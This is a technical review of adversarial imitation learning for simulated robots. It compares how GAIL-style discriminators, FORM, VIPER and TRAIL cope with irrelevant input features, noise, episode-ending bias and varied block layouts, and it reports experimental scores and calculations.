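FORM trains neither of its networks to tell expert from learner, so it is not adversarial, but it still needs regularisation. On the humanoid running task, it scored 266 when its models trained only on predictions one step ahead, 646 with up to three steps and 616 with up to five. Jaegle and colleagues describe the contribution of each regulariser as small overall, which does not fit these figures well.

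### Scores without the bits

Without any added bits, GAIfO with a gradient penalty and FORM were about equally good. The scores below are averages over three training runs.

| Task | Expert | Behavioural cloning | Plain GAIfO | GAIfO with gradient penalty | FORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher Hard | 981.3 | 892.4 | 818.7 | 783.7 | 957.3 |
| Cheetah Run | 930.5 | 227.5 | 607.6 | 921.3 | 827.9 |
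| Hopper Stand | 965.8 | 534.1 | 400.0 | 748.5 | 815.7 |
| Walker Run | 952.1 | 108.5 | 949.5 | 947.6 | 942.0 |
| Humanoid Stand | 905.9 | 780.7 | 4.9 | 856.2 | 704.6 |
| Humanoid Walk | 809.5 | 293.9 | 1.2 | 798.4 | 783.0 |

Penalised GAIfO had the higher average on eight of the 13 tasks, FORM had the higher average on four, and they tied on one. FORM is therefore not the better imitator in general, so that cannot explain any large advantage it has once the bits are present.

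Plain GAIfO failed completely on all three humanoid tasks, even with a thousand demonstrations and no added irrelevant features. Jaegle and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The penalty's success supports that explanation, but a penalty also stabilizes adversarial training in other ways. The team also tried a variational bottleneck, which limits how much information about the observation reaches the classifier. The bottleneck alone raised the score to 658 on Humanoid Walk but only 258 on Humanoid Stand. Combined with the penalty, it scored 796 and 864.

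Averages over three runs can hide large differences between them. Plain GAIfO scores 607.6 on Cheetah Run, with a standard deviation of 429.6. Since no run can score above 1,000, a spread this wide means one run almost completely failed and the other two did well.

### One observation or two

Torabi and colleagues designed GAIfO to compare pairs of consecutive states, but in these tests it receives one observation at a time. Jaegle and colleagues tried both and found single observations more stable. Adding a second observation lowered plain GAIfO's score from 608 to 5.5 on Cheetah Run, from 953 to 168 on the quadruped's running task, and from 673 to 125 on its walking task. Early experiments with more than two observations showed even stronger overfitting.

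The effect did not appear on every task. Adding a second observation made almost no difference on the walker tasks and raised the Reacher Easy score from 870 to 916. With a gradient penalty, pairs of observations scored about the same as single observations on most tasks, but higher on Hopper Stand (948 against 749) and lower on Humanoid Stand (697 against 856).

A likely reason for the collapses is that Control Suite observations already include velocities. The second observation therefore gives the discriminator little extra information about the movement, but it doubles the number of inputs in which chance differences can occur.

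In other experiments, with different inputs or regularisation, longer histories were useful or at least harmless. *Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations* (2022) compared histories of two, four and eight steps on a task in which a simulated robot stands up. Longer histories tended to speed up learning and slightly improve the result. There was no clear pattern on tasks where a person had demonstrated the motion by moving the robot by hand. *A GAN-Like Approach for Physics-Based Imitation Learning and Interactive Character Control* (2021) gives its discriminator four consecutive frames of body positions without velocities, so the discriminator can detect movement only by comparing frames. The method also uses a gradient penalty and an ensemble of 32 discriminators to limit overfitting.

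*KlaskTron-IL* reports that a single-observation discriminator led to poor play, and suggests adding observation history as the natural next step. Going by the Control Suite results, this could make play worse unless the discriminator is well regularised.

### Scores with the bits

With eight bits, FORM kept its performance as the pool shrank to ten patterns, while penalised GAIfO's performance dropped significantly. With sixteen bits, penalised GAIfO degraded more severely, and did so already at a pool of 100 patterns. At that size, FORM still did well on most tasks, but not on Humanoid Stand, where it had trailed penalised GAIfO even without the bits. GAIfO with a variational bottleneck remained sensitive to the bits, with or without the penalty.

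On the walker's running task with N = 8 and M = 10, Jaegle and colleagues compared a bit pattern that occurs in the demonstrations with one that does not, and changed nothing else. FORM's predictions were imperfect but hardly differed between the two patterns, and the walker scored well with both. Penalised GAIfO's behaviour depended heavily on the pattern, and it largely failed at the task, although it had scored 948 without the bits. This example covers only two patterns on one task, but the cause of the difference is unusually clear because the bits cannot affect the walking.

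The problem must lie mainly in GAIfO's reward. The policy also receives the bits, but it is unlikely to be the cause, because FORM's policy still worked with the same kind of network, the same reinforcement learning algorithm and the same inputs.

Behavioural cloning, which uses no discriminator, generally did worse than FORM both with and without the bits, but it was notably resilient to them on Humanoid Stand, the task where FORM was not. A cloned policy learns to ignore bits that do not help predict the expert's actions, whereas a discriminator's training does not push it to ignore them.

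Cloning is also vulnerable to irrelevant inputs when they help to predict the actions. *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (2023) tested this on CartPole, a task in which a cart balances a pole. The extra inputs were copies of real measurements multiplied by a factor that changed between training and test. Cloning performed worse as the number of extra inputs rose from 3 to 12. The bits in Jaegle and colleagues' test are much easier for cloning to handle because they carry no information about the expert's state.

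More recent evidence also suggests that cloned policies only partly ignore irrelevant inputs. In three manipulation tasks in *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning* (2026), moving a relevant object changed an ordinary cloned policy's action 5.1 to 7.6 times as much as moving a distractor did. The paper's regulariser raised this ratio to between 6.5 and 8.4.

### Coverage and memorisation

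How much the expert's and learner's bits differ depends on the number of bits, N, and the number of patterns in the pool, M. N bits allow 2^N patterns, which is 256 for eight bits and 65,536 for sixteen. If the patterns in the pool are all distinct and the learner's patterns are uniformly random, the pool covers a fraction M/2^N of the patterns the learner encounters.

A discriminator that used only the random bits could label every pattern in the pool "expert" and every other pattern "learner". It would classify all the expert data correctly and misclassify only the learner episodes whose pattern is in the pool. With equal amounts of expert and learner data, its accuracy would be 1 minus half the coverage. The last column below gives the median number of bits by which a random learner pattern differs from the nearest pattern in the pool.

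| N | M | Learner patterns covered by the pool | Best accuracy from the bits alone | Distance to nearest pool pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 3.9% | 98.0% | 2 bits |
| 8 | 100 | 39% | 80.5% | 1 bit |
| 16 | 100 | 0.15% | 99.9% | 3 bits |
| 16 | 1,000 | 1.5% | 99.2% | 2 bits |

Two of the settings need a correction. Eight bits allow only 256 patterns, so a pool of 1,000 must contain repeats. A randomly drawn pool would cover about 98% of them, which would make this setting close to a control with no domain shift. With sixteen bits and a pool of 1,000, the 1,000 demonstrations would show only about 632 different patterns if each one's pattern were picked at random from the pool, so they would cover about 1% of all patterns rather than 1.5%.

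With sixteen bits, expert and learner are almost perfectly separable at every pool size the team tested. Even a pool of 1,000 allows 99.2% accuracy, higher than the 98.0% at N = 8 and M = 10, where penalised GAIfO had already dropped. Jaegle and colleagues single out M = 100 as the setting where the damage is already severe, which suggests that GAIfO did better at M = 1,000. Separability in principle therefore does not seem to decide the outcome, since GAIfO should then have failed at M = 1,000 as well. The paper reports these scores only as curves, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

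M strongly affects how easily a network can find the separation. At M = 10, the discriminator has to store ten patterns, each of which appears in about 100 demonstrations. At M = 1,000, it has to store hundreds of arbitrary patterns, most of which appear only once or twice. Single bits are also more informative in a small pool. In a random pool of ten, a typical bit equals 1 in about 34% or 66% of the patterns instead of 50%, so the discriminator can identify the expert to some extent from single bits. In a pool of 1,000, the typical imbalance is below two percentage points. Sixteen bits provide twice as many of these clues as eight.

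The distances in the table may matter for the gradient penalty, because the penalty limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change. Separating patterns that differ in one bit takes a sharper change than separating patterns that differ in three. This would help explain why the penalty protected GAIfO less with sixteen bits and a pool of 100 than with eight bits and a pool of ten. But Jaegle and colleagues applied the penalty only to the discriminator's last two layers, so its first layer could still magnify small differences.

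The results suggest memorisation more than separability in principle, but they are not conclusive. A direct test would keep the coverage constant and vary the number of patterns. For example, 10 patterns of eight bits and 2,560 patterns of sixteen bits both give a coverage of 3.9%. The second setting would need more than the 1,000 demonstrations available here.

FORM's robustness probably also depends on how the patterns in the pool vary. To predict the bits in the next observation, the expert model only has to copy them from the current one. It can learn to copy each bit separately, provided that the bit takes both values somewhere in the demonstrations. With ten random patterns, the chance that a given bit never changes is 2 × (1/2)^10, or about 0.2%. With one pattern, no bit ever changes, and a model that always predicts the recorded pattern fits the demonstrations as well as one that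 copies. Jaegle and colleagues claim stable performance for FORM only down to M = 10, which is consistent with this explanation.

FORM's models also have to copy the bits accurately. The Gaussians they output can have standard deviations as small as 0.0001 in rescaled units. At that width, an error of 0.01 in a single bit lowers the log density by (0.01/0.0001)²/2 = 5,000, far more than any plausible difference in gait would. The models evidently used wider Gaussians or made smaller errors, and their regularisation presumably helped.

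### Limits and later tests

The bits are a favourable test for FORM because they stay fixed during an episode and so can cancel out of its reward, unlike the flickering lamp in the earlier example. They also have their own entries in the observation, whereas a camera image mixes the background and the robot in the same pixels. Jaegle and colleagues tested only on body measurements and expect images to need larger and more complex models.

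The researchers were also testing their own method, FORM. But they tuned GAIfO's gradient penalty for each environment, and the resulting GAIfO performed well without the bits, so it was not a weak baseline. They also tuned FORM for each task family. The expert model's likelihood on its training data is a poor guide to how well the learner will later imitate, so they had to run both stages of training to choose a good FORM model.

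No one appears to have independently replicated the bits test. Boborzi and colleagues came closest, comparing FORM with two adversarial methods on five locomotion tasks, but they added no irrelevant features. They wrote their own version of FORM because no official code was public. They chose each method's final policy using that method's training signals instead of the true reward, as a user without access to that reward would have to. FORM's results were more stable than the adversarial methods', but its scores were generally lower with only one or two demonstrations.

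Jaegle and colleagues' tests of the expert model suggest why. When trained on one or two demonstrations without added noise, a model of the cheetah or walker assigned new expert episodes a log-likelihood of minus infinity, a failure they had suspected would occur without regularisation. With noise that shrank during training, the values were between 39 and 48. FORM's advantage under irrelevant bits was measured with 1,000 demonstrations, and there is little reason to expect the same advantage with only a handful, the setting for which GAIL is best known.

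Escontrela and colleagues show that a reward based on predicting observations can still be sensitive to irrelevant features. Their method, VIPER, trains a video model on expert recordings and rewards the learner when the model assigns the next frame a high probability. It scored higher than AMP on 15 Control Suite tasks with camera images. But in the video game Pong, the opponent's score was zero in every expert recording. Once the opponent scored against the learner, the display no longer matched any recording, the reward became noisy, and the learner tended to play erratically. Masking the scoreboard made play more stable.

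Pong resembles the bits test at M = 1, because the opponent's score has only one value in the demonstrations. Unlike the random bits, though, the score depends partly on behaviour, since the opponent scores when the learner plays badly. VIPER also has no learner model to subtract. Adding one might not help, because it would learn to predict the new score correctly while the expert model still assigned that score a low probability.

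Likelihood rewards can also mislead for reasons unrelated to unfamiliar features. *Overcoming Knowledge Barriers* (2024) trained VIPER's video model for between 100 and 100,000 updates. Longer training raised the probability of everything in the expert recordings, including a few frames at the start of the robot lying on the ground. Lying still then earned a fairly high reward, and the learner had difficulty abandoning this behavior.

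Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Imitation from Observation*, try to combine the two approaches. Their discriminator is a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from data. It predicts the next state from the current one twice, once under the label "expert" and once under the label "learner", and classifies the transition by the difference between the two prediction errors. They argue that this discriminator is harder to overfit than an ordinary one because it has to predict a whole noise pattern instead of a single number. Testing this method with the random bits added would help to show how much of FORM's advantage comes from prediction and how much from giving up the classifier.

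## Small diagnostic tasks: noise, start states and episode endings

The random-bit tests changed only the bits, but the tasks were hard enough that a failure could still have several causes. In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built a suite of tasks so small that each one tests a single ability. They ran every algorithm with 15 random seeds for 500,000 time steps, mostly at default settings, and scaled the scores so that random actions get 0 and the expert gets 1.

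The comparison includes three implementations of GAIL, from Stable Baselines (a general reinforcement learning library), imitation (an imitation learning library) and Justin Fu (the first author of AIRL). All three are supposed to implement the same algorithm, but on some tasks one matched the expert while another did worse than random.

### Noise in both settings

NoisyObs takes place on a five-by-five grid. The agent starts in a corner and earns one point for each time step it spends in the centre cell during a 15-step episode. It observes its two coordinates and 20 random numbers, which are redrawn at every step from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

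The noise has the same distribution for expert and learner, so it adds log 1 = 0 to the log density ratio, and an optimal discriminator would ignore it. Unlike the random bits, it involves no domain shift. A discriminator can exploit the noise only by fitting chance differences between the two samples, so NoisyObs tests only finite-sample overfitting. The test is mild because Freire and colleagues supplied as many expert time steps as the algorithm had for training, whereas Ho and Ermon's smallest Walker dataset had about 200.

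Behavioural cloning was near optimal on NoisyObs, and the Stable Baselines version of GAIL did much worse than the other two versions. But it also trailed them on three tasks without irrelevant inputs, so its low score probably reflects a general weakness rather than a particular sensitivity to noise. In one of those tasks, LargestSum, the agent sees 50 numbers, all of them relevant, and must choose the half with the larger sum. Cloning matched the expert, but most algorithms fell short, so GAIL may have trouble with many inputs whether or not they are relevant. Varying the number of noise features would help to separate the two explanations. Freire and colleagues varied it from 5 to 500, but only for a method that learns from preference comparisons.

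Cloning's good result also depends on the small grid. The demonstrations contain every cell on the expert's route thousands of times, so the learner is unlikely to reach an unfamiliar position. In Parabola, where the agent traces a random curve in continuous coordinates, cloning scored close to random and most other algorithms did well. The ranking on NoisyObs is therefore a poor guide to how the algorithms would perform on a walker with noisy sensors, which keeps entering postures that no demonstration contains exactly.

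### Noise in the demonstrations only

Huang, Sun and colleagues (*DIDA*, 2024) added Gaussian noise to the expert's recorded states and left the learner's states clean. This is a domain shift because the noise distinguishes the two datasets. They tried standard deviations of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, and reported that GAIL tolerated the smallest and did worse as the noise grew.

Their main comparison, which uses 50 demonstrations and three training runs, is hard to reconcile with the claim that GAIL tolerates noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The noisy columns below use that same noise level.

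| Task | Expert | GAIL, clean | GAIL, noisy | Cloning, clean | Cloning, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,813.6 | 1,708.4 | 454.9 | 1,605.8 | 89.6 |
| Swimmer | 122.8 | 119.6 | 43.6 | 122.8 | 36.1 |

GAIL lost 73% of its return on Hopper and 64% on Swimmer, and behavioral cloning lost more. In NoisyObs, an agent could learn to ignore the noisy inputs because the coordinates were clean, but here the noise corrupts the inputs it needs.

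The size of the drop is uncertain. The paper's own method scored 2,284 on Hopper with the noise and 1,311 without it, which suggests that averages over three runs are unreliable. The kind of noise is also unclear. The paper defines it as constant over time, which would shift every state by the same amount and so simulate a miscalibrated sensor rather than a noisy one. But the paper plots the noisy states as a cloud around the clean ones, which suggests a new draw for each state.

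Huang, Sun and colleagues argue that GAIL can cope with noise so small that the expert would act almost identically on the noisy state and the clean one. This condition concerns only the expert's actions. The discriminator also compares states, so it may learn to recognise the noise even where the best action stays the same. Noise of 0.1 could therefore have little effect on the expert's decisions and still spoil the learner's reward.

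### Different starting states

InitShift is a tree with seven states, numbered 0 to 6. From state 0, action 0 leads to state 1 and action 1 to state 2. From state 1, the same two actions lead to states 3 and 4, and from state 2 they lead to states 5 and 6. Only these last four states carry a reward:

| Final state | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | +1 | −1 | −1 | +2 |

The expert starts at state 0 and takes action 1 twice, which earns +2. The learner starts at state 1, so it can reach only states 3 and 4, and its best choice is action 0.

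If the rewards of states 3 and 4 were swapped, the expert would still go to state 6, so the demonstrations would be the same, but the learner's best action would be the opposite one. No method that relies on the demonstrations alone can therefore succeed in both versions of the task.

A learner that picked at random would average 0. GAIL and other methods that learn a reward for state-action pairs did worse. Freire and colleagues explain that the expert always takes action 1, so these methods tend to reward action 1 everywhere, and that action leads the learner to state 4. Methods that learn a reward for states alone scored closer to random, and GAIfO, which also ignores actions, would probably do the same. The preference-comparison method solved the task because it received feedback on the learner's own attempts.

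The expert never visits state 1, so an optimal discriminator D is zero for both of the learner's actions there and does not favor action 1. The preference for action 1 comes from how a network generalizes to unfamiliar states, which the density ratio alone does not determine.

InitShift is a worst case because the learner cannot return to the expert's route. *SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) tested a shift that the learner can undo. In a car-racing game with image observations, every demonstration started parallel to the track, but the learner's car started at a right angle to it. Cloning did as well as the paper's method, also called SQIL, when the starts matched, but failed when they differed. SQIL gives a reward of 1 to demonstrated transitions and 0 to the learner's own, like Żołna and colleagues' oracle, and learns that states leading back to the demonstrated route are valuable.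 Most changes in a walker's posture are more like the rotated car than the tree, since the walker can often recover. But SQIL trains no discriminator, so its success does not show that GAIL's reward would still work under the same shift.

### Episode endings and the absorbing state

The two EarlyTerm tasks have three states. The agent can move back and forth between the first two until ten steps have passed, or go from the second to the terminal state, which ends the episode. In EarlyTerm+ every reward is +1, so the best policy is to keep moving between the first two states. In EarlyTerm− every reward is −1, so the best policy is to end the episode as soon as possible.

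The GAIL versions from imitation and Stable Baselines matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. Fu's version did the reverse. A discriminator that always outputs 0.5 is enough to produce this pattern. The reward −log(1 − D) is then 0.69 per step, for a total of 6.9 over ten steps and 1.4 over two, so longer episodes score higher. With log D, the totals are −6.9 and −1.4, so ending the episode early scores higher.

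Toy tasks are most informative when a method fails them. If a method fails a task with three states after 500,000 training steps, neither a small network nor a lack of data plausibly explains the failure. Passing is weaker evidence. For example, a good score on EarlyTerm+ alone would have looked like successful imitation.

A better discriminator does not necessarily remove the bias. In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert goes from state A to state B and then to a goal. The learner goes from A to B, back to A, to B again and then to the goal. The move from A to B makes up half of both datasets, so the optimal discriminator output, D, is 1/2. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's data and a quarter of the learner's, so D is 2/3. The expert never moves back to A, so D is 0 for that move. With natural logarithms, the reward −log(1 − D) is 0.69, 1.10 and 0 for these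 three moves. At a discount of 0.99, the direct route earns 1.78 and the detour 2.44. The direct route earns more only if the discount is below about 0.73.

The trouble is that the algorithm counts everything after the end of an episode as zero. Zero is the worst possible future if rewards are always positive and the best possible one if they are always negative. Kostrikov and colleagues' absorbing state replaces this zero with a learned value:

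1. Whenever an episode of the expert or the learner ends in a terminal state, add an absorbing state that leads only to itself. An extra input marks it with a 1, and all its other inputs are 0.
2. Train the discriminator on these absorbing states along with the rest of the data, so that it learns a reward r(s_a) for them.
3. Include that reward in the return from the final step T:

R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + Σ γ^(t−T) r(s_a), summed over t = T+1, T+2, … = r(s_T, a_T) + γ r(s_a)/(1 − γ).

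At γ = 0.99, the last term is 99 times the absorbing state's reward. If D is 0.5 everywhere, ending an episode is now worth the same as continuing it. If the learner falls more often than the expert, absorbing states are more common in the learner's data and get a low reward. If the expert finishes a task quickly, absorbing states are common in the expert's data and get a high reward.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. With −log(1 − D) and no correction, the learner failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations, but with the correction it soon learned to imitate them. The drawbacks, according to *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021), are having to write extra code around each environment and turning a finite task into an infinite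 one.

Sometimes expert and learner cannot end their episodes in the same way. In two of Orsini and colleagues' tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, human demonstrators stopped when they considered the task complete, but the learner's episodes always lasted 200 steps, so the learner may be unable to match the demonstrations exactly. On these tasks, the reward −log(1 − D) did better than the logit, which had been the best reward for demonstrations from trained agents. Orsini and colleagues suspect this is because the Jensen-Shannon divergence is bounded, which limits the penalty for visiting a state the expert never visits.

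### How Gym tasks can mislead

Many imitation studies use the simulated robots of OpenAI Gym, and several of these tasks end when the robot falls. Humanoid, for example, ends when the head drops below a certain height. Jaegle and colleagues point out that an agent can do well on such a task either by imitating the expert or by making the episode last. Kostrikov and colleagues demonstrated this on Hopper with an untrained discriminator that always output 0.5. Without any demonstrations, the agent scored about 1,000, which was a third of the expert's score and more than behavioural cloning achieved.

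This bias can hide the harm from an irrelevant feature. Suppose the expert's floor is grey and the learner's is blue, and the discriminator gives D = 0.05 to everything the learner does. The reward −log(1 − D) is then 0.05 per step regardless of gait, but because it is positive, the walker earns more by staying upright. Experimenters might see a respectable score and conclude that GAIL tolerates the change of colour. With log D, the reward would be −3.0 per step, and the walker would do best to fall at once. In an episode of fixed length, the walker would learn nothing from either reward.

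Orsini and colleagues found that, with the absorbing state in place, the logit reward did best on all tasks with demonstrations from trained agents, and −log(1 − D) fell behind on Humanoid and on a task in which a robot hand turns a pen. Longer episodes go with better behaviour in both of these tasks, so the uncorrected bias would have favoured −log(1 − D) there.

Even with the correction, these tasks are not a clean test. According to the imitation library's documentation, designers choose the ending rule by hand for each task, so the rule gives away information about the reward. In CartPole and MountainCar, an algorithm only has to learn whether the reward is positive or negative. The absorbing state lets every algorithm exploit this information equally, but does not remove it. In a walking task, the discriminator can learn from the absorbing-state marker alone that the expert rarely falls.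 For this reason, the library does not train GAIL on variable-length tasks by default, and its documentation recommends fixed-length versions. Some Gym tasks, such as HalfCheetah, already have a fixed length.

Even with a fixed episode length, the narrow range of starting states remains a problem. According to Jaegle and colleagues, every Gym robot starts in a single stable posture with a little noise added. Test episodes therefore begin almost exactly like the demonstrations, and even cloning can do well on episodes that are meant to be new. The Control Suite instead draws starting postures from the whole range of configurations.

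Gym tasks start each episode from a narrow range of states, so four demonstrations cover the possible starts fairly well. Control Suite tasks can start from a huge number of postures, and GAIL's discriminator could memorise the four shown in four demonstrations. GAIL's success with a handful of Gym demonstrations is therefore weak evidence about how it would perform when the starting layout changes between episodes, such as when a robot arm handles objects scattered on a table.

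## Robot manipulation from camera images

When a robot arm handles objects on a table, each episode can begin with a different arrangement of objects, which the discriminator can memorise. Żołna and colleagues found that GAIL often fails on such tasks because its discriminator identifies the demonstrations by these arrangements. Their method, Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning (TRAIL), trains the discriminator to ignore them.

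### The arms, the cameras and the demonstrations

All the experiments took place in a physics simulator with two workspaces, a 20 cm square for a Kinova Jaco arm and a 35 cm square for a Sawyer arm. People recorded 100 demonstrations of each task by steering the arm with a 3D motion controller. A test episode lasts 200 steps and earns one point for each step at which the task is solved, so the maximum score is 200.

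The policy receives 64-by-64-pixel images, from one camera for the Jaco and two for the Sawyer, along with readings such as joint positions and forces. The discriminator receives single camera frames and no actions. Żołna and colleagues call their baseline GAIL, but it is closer to GAIfO because its discriminator doesn't receive actions. The baseline uses the original reward, −log(1 − D). The reinforcement learning algorithm, D4PG, trains on a memory of both the learner's experience and the demonstrations.

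Unless stated otherwise, the discriminators trained on images that were randomly cropped, rotated and changed in brightness, contrast and colour saturation, with noise added. This data augmentation makes exact pixels harder to memorise.

### Two extra blocks

GAIL learned to lift a red cube with the Sawyer when the cube was alone on the table. It failed on three harder tasks that TRAIL solved: block stacking with the Sawyer, insertion with the Jaco, and stacking a banana-shaped object with the Jaco. The researchers did not design these tasks to test irrelevant features, although the insertion scene contains distractors. It is hard to tell why GAIL failed, because the tasks are difficult in many ways and behavioural cloning also did badly on them.

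A more controlled test added a green and a blue block to the lifting task. With early stopping, which cuts the learner's episodes short, GAIL's best average score dropped from about 165 to about 30. TRAIL scored about 155 without the extra blocks and 180 with them. Cloning also had to find the red cube among the three blocks, and it did about as well as it had without the extra two, so they did not make the cube much harder to find or lift.

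A rough calculation shows why two blocks make such a difference. If the Sawyer's workspace is divided into 49 squares, each 5 cm wide, and each block can start in any of them, 100 random demonstrations with only the red cube cover about 87% of its possible starting squares. The cube's position therefore rarely identifies an episode as the learner's. With three blocks, there are 49³, or about 118,000, possible arrangements, and 100 demonstrations cover less than 0.1% of them, so nearly every learner episode starts with a layout that appears in no demonstration.

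The block layout is an undersampled factor, like the random bits in Jaegle and colleagues' tests, but it is harder to remove from the input. The discriminator needs the red cube's position to detect whether the arm is lifting it, and the same images also show the other two blocks.

### Starting from the demonstrated layouts

Żołna and colleagues then changed only the learner's practice layouts, so that each practice episode copied the block positions of a randomly chosen demonstration. Test episodes still began with new layouts. The discriminator could no longer use the 100 layouts to distinguish expert from learner at the start of an episode, because both now used the same ones. In the earlier notation, the offset log [p_E(b) / p_L(b)] becomes log 1 = 0.

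GAIL with early stopping did much better in this version, which kept the extra blocks on the table and removed only the difference in layouts. This is stronger evidence about the cause than the original drop in score, because the extra blocks could have caused that drop by getting in the gripper's way or by making the policy's images harder to interpret.

Copying the layouts may also have helped because the learner's memory then held a successful demonstration for every layout it practised on, which could make practice easier regardless of what the discriminator does. But practising on only 100 layouts should make it harder for the learner to handle new ones in the test.

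The recovery was incomplete, and TRAIL still did best. One possible reason is that the discriminator can memorise other details of the recordings, such as the arm's path, once the episode has started.

### Demonstrations outside the training set

A discriminator that has learned what lifting looks like should give high outputs for expert demonstrations it was not trained on. Żołna and colleagues recorded 25 further demonstrations of lifting with distractors and kept them out of training. The discriminator of GAIL with early stopping gave almost the maximum output for the training demonstrations, but its output for the new ones averaged only about 0.25. TRAIL's discriminator gave almost the same average output for both sets.

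The same kind of human expert performed the same task in both sets, so the quality of the behaviour is constant in this comparison. A drop in the learner's score could come from either poor behaviour or a poor reward, but here the fault must lie in the discriminator. An output of 0.25 corresponds to a reward of 0.29, less than the 0.69 that a discriminator guessing at random would give. The result is more striking because early stopping keeps successful behaviour rare in the learner's data. A raised cube should therefore have been a reliable sign of the expert, yet the output seems to have depended mostly on something else.

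The test does not identify which details the discriminator memorised. Two extra classifiers, attached to the discriminator's image-processing layers without altering them, help to narrow this down:

- One had to tell expert from learner using only the first frames of each episode, before the arm had done anything.
- The other had to predict a random label. The researchers split the demonstrations into two halves by chance, and the classifier had to say which half a frame came from.

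Both classifiers were more accurate on features from GAIL with early stopping than on TRAIL's. The random label has no connection to the task, so a classifier can predict it only by recognising individual demonstrations. Neither classifier should drop to 50% accuracy, because even a good discriminator has to represent the position of the red cube, which helps to identify a demonstration.

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, saw the same problem develop during training. Their simulated Jaco arm had to lift a banana-shaped object from a tray of four objects, and the 50 demonstrations came from a trained agent instead of a person. GAIL's discriminator accepted the training demonstrations throughout, but it accepted fewer and fewer of the held-out ones as the policy improved. This fits Żołna and colleagues' account of how a better learner pushes the discriminator towards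 irrelevant features.

In Xu and Denil's tests, only the discriminator worked from images. The policy received a short list of measurements, so trouble interpreting images cannot explain its failures. On the Control Suite's walker task, all their methods came close to the expert, including GAIL without augmentation. On the lifting task, GAIL without augmentation overfitted from the start and its policy did not learn. A good result on a locomotion task is therefore weak evidence that a method will work for manipulation, even when the discriminator uses images in both.

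### An expert that looks different

Żołna and colleagues also tested a domain shift by giving the expert's robot a different appearance from the learner's, with the distractor blocks still on the table. The discriminator can recognise the expert's robot in any frame that shows it, so matching the starting layouts would not help. GAIL made no real progress. TRAIL learned more slowly than before but eventually did better than behavioural cloning, which the change did not affect.

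In separate lifting tests, GAIL failed when the expert had a different robot body and did worse when the expert's object had a different colour. TRAIL did better in both cases and learned the task. These results show that GAIL's problem extends beyond undersampled layouts. They provide less evidence about the mechanism, because the researchers did not repeat the held-out test for the changed robot.

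### A reward that ignores behaviour

The oracle test described earlier addresses two questions left open by the layout and held-out tests, namely whether an uninformative reward alone would be enough to cause the failure and how bad the failure would be. Agents whose reward ignored their behaviour reached about half of TRAIL's score on lifting, but averaged less than 5 out of 200 with the two distractors.

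The oracle test fixes the reward by hand, so it shows that learning can fail without unstable discriminator training or a badly chosen learning rate. Near-perfect separation of expert and learner is enough to ruin learning on the task with distractors. The held-out test indicates that the trained discriminator was approaching such separation.

But the oracle reward is the same in both versions of the task, so the discriminator cannot be why adding the blocks reduced the score from half of TRAIL's to almost nothing. The cause is probably the critic, the network in D4PG that predicts future reward. It trains on demonstrations labelled 1 and learner experience labelled 0, so it too can predict the label from the block layout alone. With a single cube, the layouts overlap more, and the critic has to learn which states lead to those in the demonstrations. TRAIL's critic received the same images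 and still worked with the distractors present, so a reward that depends on behaviour seems to be enough to prevent this failure.

Together, the tests give good evidence that the discriminator memorises the layouts in the demonstrations because there are few of them, and that the resulting reward is therefore unaffected by most of what the arm does. The evidence is strongest for lifting with distractors. The same explanation is plausible for the harder stacking and insertion tasks, but Żołna and colleagues did not run the full set of tests on them.

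### How TRAIL constrains the discriminator

TRAIL relies on the fact that some frames contain no useful information about the task. At the start of an episode, the arm has not yet done anything, so a discriminator that can already tell expert from learner must be using something irrelevant. TRAIL collects such frames from both expert and learner into what Żołna and colleagues call constraining sets. It then requires the discriminator's accuracy on them to be no better than chance:

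½ × (share of expert frames with D ≥ ½) + ½ × (share of learner frames with D < ½) ≤ ½.

One update of the discriminator works as follows.

1. Take a batch of ordinary expert and learner frames and calculate GAIL's usual cross-entropy loss.
2. Take a second batch from the constraining sets and measure the discriminator's accuracy on it.
3. If the accuracy is 50% or higher, calculate the cross-entropy loss on the second batch and subtract it from the first loss, multiplied by a weight λ. Żołna and colleagues set λ to 1.
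4. If the accuracy is below 50%, use the first loss alone.

Subtracting the loss makes the update lower D for expert frames in the constraining set and raise it for learner frames, so the discriminator unlearns whatever distinguished them. For example, if it correctly labels 90% of the expert's early frames and 80% of the learner's, its accuracy is 85% and the loss is subtracted. The subtraction stops once the discriminator can no longer tell these frames apart, which keeps it from learning the opposite labels.

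The condition applies only to the frames in the constraining sets. Limiting a discriminator's accuracy on all frames would not have the same effect, because it could suppress relevant features as well as irrelevant ones. In *KlaskTron-IL*, for example, GAIL's discriminator was only 55–60% accurate, yet the learned play was poor.

By default, the constraining sets contain the first ten frames of every episode, which is half a second for the Jaco and one second for the Sawyer. On two Jaco tasks, putting an object in a box and stacking the banana, anything from 1 to 20 frames worked well, and performance declined gradually beyond 20. This decline is expected because later frames show the arm approaching the object, so the reversed loss would also remove useful information.

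A second option is to use episodes from a random policy run in both the expert's and the learner's settings. These episodes cover more arm positions, but collecting them requires access to the expert's setting, which is unavailable if the demonstrations are old recordings. On the task with the different-looking robot, the two options did equally well, and combining them brought no visible gain. *Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints* (2021) also collects random behaviour in both settings to constrain its discriminator, so it too needs access to the expert's setting.

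The condition does not guarantee that the discriminator will ignore the layout later in an episode. A flexible network could recognise early frames by the arm's resting position and ignore the blocks only in those frames. TRAIL's similar outputs for training and held-out demonstrations suggest that this did not happen to any great extent. It may be easier for a network to learn to ignore the two blocks altogether than to ignore them for only one second.

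The main limitation is that someone has to know which frames are free of task information. This is easy when the arm starts at rest above a table. It would be harder if the recordings began halfway through a movement, or if the starting state already reflected the expert's skill. Early frames also don't show irrelevant differences that appear only later, such as a person walking into the background towards the end of every demonstration.

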